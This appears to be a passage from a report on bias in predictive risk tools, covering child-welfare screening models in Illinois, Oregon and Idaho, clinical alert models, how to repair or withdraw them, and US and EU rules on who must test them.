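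Looking for a less biased model without knowing what caused the bias can be slow. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the lending company Upstart, which began in 2020 under an agreement with the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax. The investigators found a racial difference in approvals, then built models with many combinations of variables to look for a less discriminatory one. They found a candidate, though it was less accurate, and Upstart had already replaced the model under review by the time the investigation ended. Black and colleagues suggest that better diagnostic tools could have led to an answer sooner. That is plausible but untested, and their survey found few such tools. Most of the research they reviewed concerned statistical modelling, and much less dealt with deployment and monitoring.

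### Other ways of sorting biases

Standards bodies classify bias differently. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes systemic bias, which comes from the practices of institutions; statistical and computational bias, which comes from data and algorithms; and human bias, which comes from the way people think. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, divides the sources into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions.

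| Situation | Suresh and Guttag | Schwartz and colleagues | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test cases do not represent the use population | Evaluation bias | Statistical bias, under selection and sampling | No separate category |
| A worker follows a wrong score against better evidence | Deployment bias | Human bias | Human cognitive bias |
| An organisation uses the tool outside its planned domain | Deployment bias for a new task, representation bias for a new population | Statistical bias, under use and interpretation | No separate category |

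The NIST classification places "deployment bias" under human bias in groups. It places use outside the planned domain under statistical bias, where the glossary defines "emergent bias" and "concept drift" identically. Someone looking for everything that can go wrong after launch would therefore have to search two branches. The scheme's advantage is that it covers institutions as well as software. Schwartz and colleagues warn that making people aware of their biases is not enough to control them, so staff training alone may not solve the hospital's 13-point problem.

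The ISO/IEC report treats testing and deployment as stages at which an organisation can find and reduce bias, not as sources of it. This is consistent with the point that a poor test does not create a model's weakness, but it leaves no term for a misleading test result, which is often why an organisation chose the tool. The report also warns that a system is likely to have several sources of bias, and that looking for one will probably not uncover the rest. Its classification is still published in Singapore Standards' *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2026), a current edition from the country's Biomedical and Health Standards Committee.

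Coston and colleagues start from validity, a social-science term for whether a measure or model captures what its makers intend. They describe evaluation bias as one threat to validity and discuss reliability separately, including whether a tool keeps working as people and policies change. They acknowledge that their categories overlap too. Their order of questions is valuable because they ask whether a tool predicts the right thing before asking whether it is fair. An evaluator who follows it will check the outcome being predicted before calculating any differences in percentages.

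The terms evaluation bias and deployment bias are more convenient for dividing up responsibility, because they correspond to a test report and a set of decisions that an evaluator can obtain and compare. The NIST and ISO/IEC lists are more useful afterwards, as a source of possible explanations. For instance, if staff act on fewer flags for group B, the evaluator can look in the logs for evidence that automation bias, confirmation bias or the design of the screen is responsible.

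## Correcting or withdrawing a tool, and who must act

A repair helps only if it addresses the part of the process that failed. An organisation can learn more about a model by using better test data, and can change how staff use the model's output by introducing a new default or display.

| What the checks found | Repair | What the repair cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The reported result does not hold locally | Re-test on local cases and report results for each group | Reduce the model's errors |
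| Predicted risks are too high or too low, but the ranking is sound | Recalibrate | Find people whom the model ranks too low |
| The model ranks one group badly | Retrain with more cases or better features for that group | Correct a distorted record of outcomes |
| Staff use the score for an untested decision | Restrict the purpose until someone has tested it | Meet the need that led staff to use the score |
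| A default or threshold triggers the wrong actions | Change it, then test again | Improve the ranking |
| Staff misread the output | Redesign the display and train users | Expose a wrong score that looks plausible |
| Nobody knows whether the tool improves decisions | Run a field trial | Detect effects on very rare outcomes |

### Repairing a weak model

At the invented hospital from the previous section, a local re-test found that the model's sensitivity for group B was 60%, not the reported 80%. The hospital now has to decide what to do about the model.

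Recalibration is enough if only the size of the predicted risks is wrong. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local outcomes:

log-odds of the corrected risk = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the original risk.

Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome only 10% of the time. Their odds should be 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 4, so the hospital multiplies the predicted odds by 4/9. If the same correction fits everyone else (*b* = 1), a prediction of 50% becomes about 31%. The patients stay ranked in the same order of risk, so the AUC does not change.

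Changing the order requires retraining. Cao's extra training on Michigan patients greatly improved the kidney model at Michigan, but among veterans the model still performed worse for women than for men. If the hospital retrains on the cases from its re-test, it needs new cases to test the result. A hospital with a proprietary model may have to ask the seller to retrain it, or lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

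### Why more data does not cure misuse

Staff at the invented hospital acted on 95% of the correct flags in group A and 70% of those in group B. Suppose the developer collects so much data that the model flags everyone who has the outcome. If staff respond as before, they will reach 95 of every 100 people with the outcome in group A and 70 of every 100 in group B. The gap will have narrowed from 33 points to 25, but it will still be larger than the model's own gap of 20 points before the improvement.

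More data help even less when people use a score for a decision it was not designed to inform, such as when a judge uses a forecast of rearrest to set the length of a sentence.

### Why training users does not cure a bad test

Suppose the hospital leaves the model unchanged but trains its staff to act on every correct flag, and they still find the few people they already found without one. They would reach 82 people in group A and 63 in group B, a gap of 19 points, because staff would still miss most of the people the model misses. Training could do harm if the course includes the developer's 80% figure, since staff would see less reason to worry about unflagged patients in group B.

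Training works best when it corrects a specific misunderstanding, such as reading a sepsis score of 60 as a 60% risk. It does little to protect users from plausible errors, which misled the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment even when they saw explanations.

When people are using a tool wrongly, an organisation should usually start by restricting what the tool may be used for, because it can do so immediately. Changing a default may then achieve more than a training course, as the contrast between Allegheny's default and the purely advisory score in the Colorado trial suggests. But the two counties differ in other ways, and any new default needs its own trial.

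### Deciding when to stop

An organisation should write down its reasons for stopping before launch, when nobody yet has a decision to defend. Any of these would be enough:

- A serious objection would remain even if the predictions were perfect, and the organisation cannot change the predicted outcome or the use.
- The re-test falls below the agreed minimum, overall or for one group, and nobody can improve the model.
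- Staff keep using the score for a decision that nobody has tested.
- The organisation cannot obtain the outcomes, decisions or code it needs to find out whether the tool does harm.

The rule also has to cover cases where the evidence is unclear. Suppose the agreed minimum sensitivity is 60% and the tool flags 25 of 50 people with the outcome. The estimate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Because that interval includes 60%, an organisation that withdraws tools only when they are shown to fall below the minimum will keep this one, while an organisation that requires proof that a tool meets the minimum will switch it off. If the tool has not been tested in a trial, the people who want to keep it should have to supply the proof. If a trial has shown that an alert saves lives, it is more reasonable to require proof from those who want to withdraw it.

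Withdrawal can be temporary. In the meantime, the software can keep calculating scores without showing them to anyone, which protects people from misuse of the scores and produces new test data. Whatever replaces the tool also needs testing, even if it is unaided human judgement.

### Illinois ends its contract

Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, which compared current child-protection cases with those of children who had died or suffered severe maltreatment. Eckerd Connects, a child-welfare organisation, had built it in Florida. Associated Press (2017) reported in December that Illinois would end the $366,000 programme. Beverly Walker, who directed the state's child-welfare department, said the tool wasn't "predicting any of the bad cases".

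The Chronicle of Social Change, drawing on the *Chicago Tribune*'s reporting, lists three factors behind the decision. The tool had not given a high-risk rating to several children who later died. Alerts had overwhelmed caseworkers, with 4,100 children assigned a "90 percent or greater probability of death or injury". The state had also awarded the contract without competitive bids.

If those probabilities had been correct, about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered injury. Eckerd Connects replied that the score showed how closely a child matched past cases, not the chance of death or serious injury. It conceded that the wording on the state's portal was confusing and said it had corrected the wording. It also said the state had acknowledged multiple errors in the data the state supplied. Eckerd said it recommended giving the results to experienced reviewers, not front-line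 caseworkers.

This reply describes deployment bias. New wording could correct the misreading, and sending alerts to reviewers could relieve caseworkers. Neither change would show whether the model could identify the children in most danger. Eckerd believed that accurate data would have produced different results. The state could have checked this by rerunning the model on corrected records.

Walker's reason is also incomplete as a test result, because one cannot calculate the tool's sensitivity from several missed deaths without knowing how many such cases it caught. Illinois had good grounds to suspend the tool, but the published reasons do not show that it could not be fixed.

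### Oregon replaces its tool

Oregon introduced its Safety at Screening Tool in 2018. The state's Department of Human Services (DHS) took the procedure from Allegheny's tool and added a statistical correction for historical bias. The model used only the state's child-welfare records.

In May 2022, the department told staff that the hotline would stop using the algorithm at the end of June (Ho and Burke, 2022, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*). It said it wanted to reduce disparities in its choice of families to investigate. A spokesman added that the algorithm would not work with the state's new screening process, but declined to give further details or discuss the disparities. The announcement came weeks after an Associated Press report on racial disparities in Allegheny's scores, and after Senator Ron Wyden had questioned Oregon about racial bias.

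These reasons do not show which bias, if either, Oregon had found. The correction may have failed, staff may have responded to scores unevenly, or the tool may not have suited the new procedure. Only results for each group, with and without the workers' decisions, could distinguish between these explanations.

Oregon replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a standard assessment that hotline staff complete. Khamnohack, the hotline's manager, wrote that the assessment helps staff decide whether a report needs a visit and how quickly. She expected more consistent, accurate and equitable decisions. The state can test that claim the same way it would test one about an algorithm.

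The Oregon Department of Human Services' *SDM® Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024) is the hotline's manual for the replacement. StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* (December 2025) nevertheless lists Oregon among current users of predictive models. Lists of adopters are therefore a poor guide to which tools are still in use.

Oregon also paused a pilot of a second tool, for deciding when children in foster care could go home. Ho and Burke report that the state paused it because the data were inadequate. This is a clearer example of a sound reason to stop, because it is clear what someone would have to correct before restarting.

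### Adoption since the withdrawals

Idaho planned to start piloting the model in January 2026 and go statewide in March. StateScoop describes three modules: risk scores at intake, scores and case histories for supervision, and a tool for finding family relationships. *Recognize* (Brodsky, 2026), a report from an advocacy group that supports such models, states that the model was in use across the state by June.

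A few months of use cannot show whether children are safer. Idaho also hopes to reduce unnecessary investigations and improve prevention services, which involve different decisions and need different tests.

The US government now encourages states to follow. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), part of the federal health department, argues in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026) that the manual tools most agencies use take a long time to complete and have minimal predictive accuracy, while automated models are more accurate and consistent. In August it awarded $6 million to 10 jurisdictions (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026), including roughly $600,000 to Indiana (Indiana Department of Child Services, *DCS to receive grant from ACF*, 2026). States without a grant can claim a 50% federal match for certain costs, Fox-Sowell reports.

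ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires grantees to monitor their models, explain how they will recalibrate them, and check whether the risk thresholds suit their jurisdiction, including opportunities for staff to override them. These are some of the steps a careful agency would take anyway. The projects last three years from September 2026. If a tool predicts removal within two years, only children scored in the first year can be followed for the full two years before the project ends.

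The terms also bar spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, to the extent the law permits. An agency that plans to compare error rates between racial groups should ask ACF in writing whether the ban covers that work. If it does, the agency will need another source of funding for the comparison, which is one of the most important checks.

Supporters reasonably argue that withdrawing a model does not remove bias, because workers' judgement and manual checklists have errors too. The Colorado trial gives this argument some support, but other evidence is weaker than supporters suggest. Brodsky reports that Los Angeles County's tool was associated with a 23% reduction in child deaths and near-deaths, but an association cannot separate the tool's effect from that of other changes in the same period. A randomized trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, found fewer repeat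 reports, but its results were still unpublished in June 2026. Brodsky also describes Allegheny's evaluations as independent, although two of the tool's developers co-wrote the study of racial disparities that the report cites.

A United Nations report cited by StateScoop argues that data tools can direct more surveillance at poor and minority families. It found that more than 75% of US children removed from their parents enter care because of alleged neglect, often connected with poverty. A more accurate model would not answer that objection, because these families may need housing or food. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) quotes an internal ACF report that says the tools' benefits outweigh their risks but warns that they cannot substitute for a strong workforce.

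The UK Government is supporting local authorities in using AI and other digital technologies in children's social care. *Predictive AI in children’s social care*, by the family-law barrister Bath, evaluates this approach and urges a pause. General support for AI does not settle whether councils should score families, because a model that predicts harm needs very different tests from software that drafts case notes.

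### Reporting and appraisal standards

Medical researchers have written standards that cover much of this work, though none is legally binding. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for articles about developing or testing a prediction model. Researchers who follow it report the source of their data, the outcome, the intended users and the model's performance, including in important subgroups. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge whether a study's methods make its results unreliable and whether the model suits their own patients. Both mainly address evaluation bias.

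DECIDE-AI, from 2022, applies to early, small-scale studies of decision support in live clinical use. Researchers following it report who used the system, what training they had, how often they disagreed with it and which errors occurred. This makes it the most useful of the three for finding deployment bias.

A study can report every item on the TRIPOD+AI checklist and still describe a model that performs badly. A hospital can still use such checklists when buying a tool, by refusing to proceed until the seller supplies the missing items.

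### US rules for clinical software

Before selling software regulated as a medical device in the United States, the maker generally has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the software's intended use. This requirement covers evaluation bias but does much less about deployment bias, because federal law lets clinicians use a legally marketed device for other conditions.

Some decision-support software is exempt. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it must meet four conditions:

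- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health-care professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional need not rely primarily on it.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, this exemption did not cover software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, so a hospital should ask the seller for the product's current status and the intended use that goes with it.

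The last condition assumes that professionals who can review the reasons for a recommendation will not rely on it too heavily. Jabbour's experiment gives reason to doubt this. A maker could meet the condition without showing that any clinician notices a biased recommendation.

Child-protection scores are not medical devices, so medical-device law does not cover them. ACF's monitoring conditions apply only to agencies that accepted its grants.

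### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system or has it developed under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. A county that commissioned its own tool, as Allegheny did, could be both. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include some that control access to essential public services and some that are safety components of regulated products.

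As adopted in 2024, the Act requires providers of these systems to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. They must consider where and in what setting the system will be used, look for harmful biases, and design the system so that people can oversee it and remain aware of automation bias. These duties cover evaluation bias and part of deployment bias.

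Deployers must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to intervene, and monitor the system. If they control the input data, they must make sure the data suit the intended purpose. An organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's duties. Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before using most systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

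None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under the product laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in service when the rules start | 2 August 2030 |

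This is partly because technical standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Two provisions already apply. The first requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee any particular level. The second allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Safeguards include restricted access and deletion once the bias has been corrected. The regulation recognises that biases can result from deployers' actions, but the second provision expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for them.

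### Harms that no one has to check

| Rule or standard | Who must act | Evaluation bias | Deployment bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI | Researchers and reviewers who adopt them | Main subject | Little |
| DECIDE-AI | Researchers who adopt it | Partly | Main subject |
| US device law | The maker, unless the software is exempt | For the stated intended use | Little |
| ACF grant terms | Grantees | Monitoring and recalibration | Thresholds and overrides |
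| EU AI Act, provider's duties | The provider, from 2027 or 2028 | Data and bias checks | Design for human oversight |
| EU AI Act, deployer's duties | The deployer, from 2027 or 2028 | Input data it controls | Use, oversight and monitoring |

Even after 2028, neither the provider's duties nor the deployer's might cover some harms. Suppose a provider tests a sepsis model properly and a hospital follows the instructions, but night staff respond to fewer of the alerts for patients in group B. Unless the instructions require the hospital to compare staff decisions by group, neither organisation clearly has to do so. Discrimination law may still offer a remedy afterwards if someone discovers the harm.

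Older products are another gap. The high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A private hospital could change who receives a model's alerts, which can change the tool's effects without any change to its design.

Child protection may fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III does not name the screening of maltreatment reports, and the 2026 amendments did not change that list. Its entry on public benefits and services might cover a tool that decides who receives family support, but it applies less clearly to a decision to investigate. An agency should get legal advice on its own use and carry out the checks either way.

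The law firm Paul, Weiss says that under draft European Commission guidance, providers of general-purpose chatbots should exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts if they want to avoid the high-risk duties. If a hospital then builds a triage service on such a chatbot, it may find that nobody has tested the chatbot for triage and that the hospital is now responsible for doing so.

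A contract can assign some of this work before the law does. It should state who re-tests the model and how often, who supplies the logs, who pays for retraining, and who can switch the tool off without the other party's consent. The people being scored can also help find errors if they can see their scores and the records behind them. Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) reports that Allegheny did not show families their scores, and that its director feared doing so could discourage people from seeking services. Larimer County in Colorado, which was testing a similar tool, planned to share scores with families.
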